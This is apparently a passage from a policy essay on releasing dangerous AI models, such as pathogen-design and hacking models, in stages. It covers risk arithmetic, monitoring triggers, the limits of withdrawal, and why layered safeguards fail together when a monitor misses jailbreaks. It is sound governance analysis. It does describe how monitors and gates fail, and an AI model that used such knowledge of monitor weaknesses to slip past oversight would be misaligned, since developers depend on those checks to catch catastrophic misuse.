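A model that helps to design pathogens needs a strict gate even if the developer hosts it, because one failure could start an epidemic. Even if every user is vetted, the total risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vetted user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting an epidemic with the model's help, or of losing the account to somebody who does. The yearly risk of an epidemic is then 0.1 per cent with 100 users and about 9.5 per cent with 10,000. A developer that widens access in stages may have to stop permanently at a small group of scientists, or remove the ability before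 offering the model more widely.

Monitoring is still valuable in this case because a novice would probably need weeks of help, which gives the developer a chance to notice him before he has made anything. Triggers should therefore respond to early warnings, such as a classifier that has stopped checking some requests, without waiting for evidence of harm. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Some of these would take years, far longer than the head start defenders have had in hacking.

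### Reversibility and cost

A critic could object that these designs let a developer call any release reversible, on the grounds that it is starting small, watching closely and ready to withdraw the model. This danger is real, because withdrawing access does not undo what people have already done with the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable, users kept any code the model had written for them. Withdrawal also gets harder as more customers build products on a model and expect it to keep working.

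A developer can answer this objection only by limiting the claim. It should name the harms that withdrawing the model would prevent, show in a drill that it can act before they happen, and publish the conditions that would make it act. For harms that spread on their own, such as an epidemic, it should not count its ability to switch the model off as a safeguard. Under these rules, the developer could not call publishing the weights reversible.

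Other critics could object that combined designs add expense and delay without adding safety. Monitoring uses computing power, as OpenAI found with Astra, and each extra review delays some honest defenders. More layers can also give false comfort when they share a weakness. If a monitor misses 10 per cent of severe jailbreaks, a rollback trigger or error budget that relies on it will miss the same 10 per cent. By contrast, if vetting keeps out 90 per cent of criminals and its failures are unrelated to the monitor's, only about 1 per cent of criminals' attempts will get past both.

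A developer with limited money should choose protections that fail for different reasons and leave out those that do not fit the case. An error budget does nothing for published weights, and for pathogen design it could do harm by making some exposure look acceptable. For a hosted hacking model, an outside check on the monitor would probably help more than a second rule that depends on the monitor.
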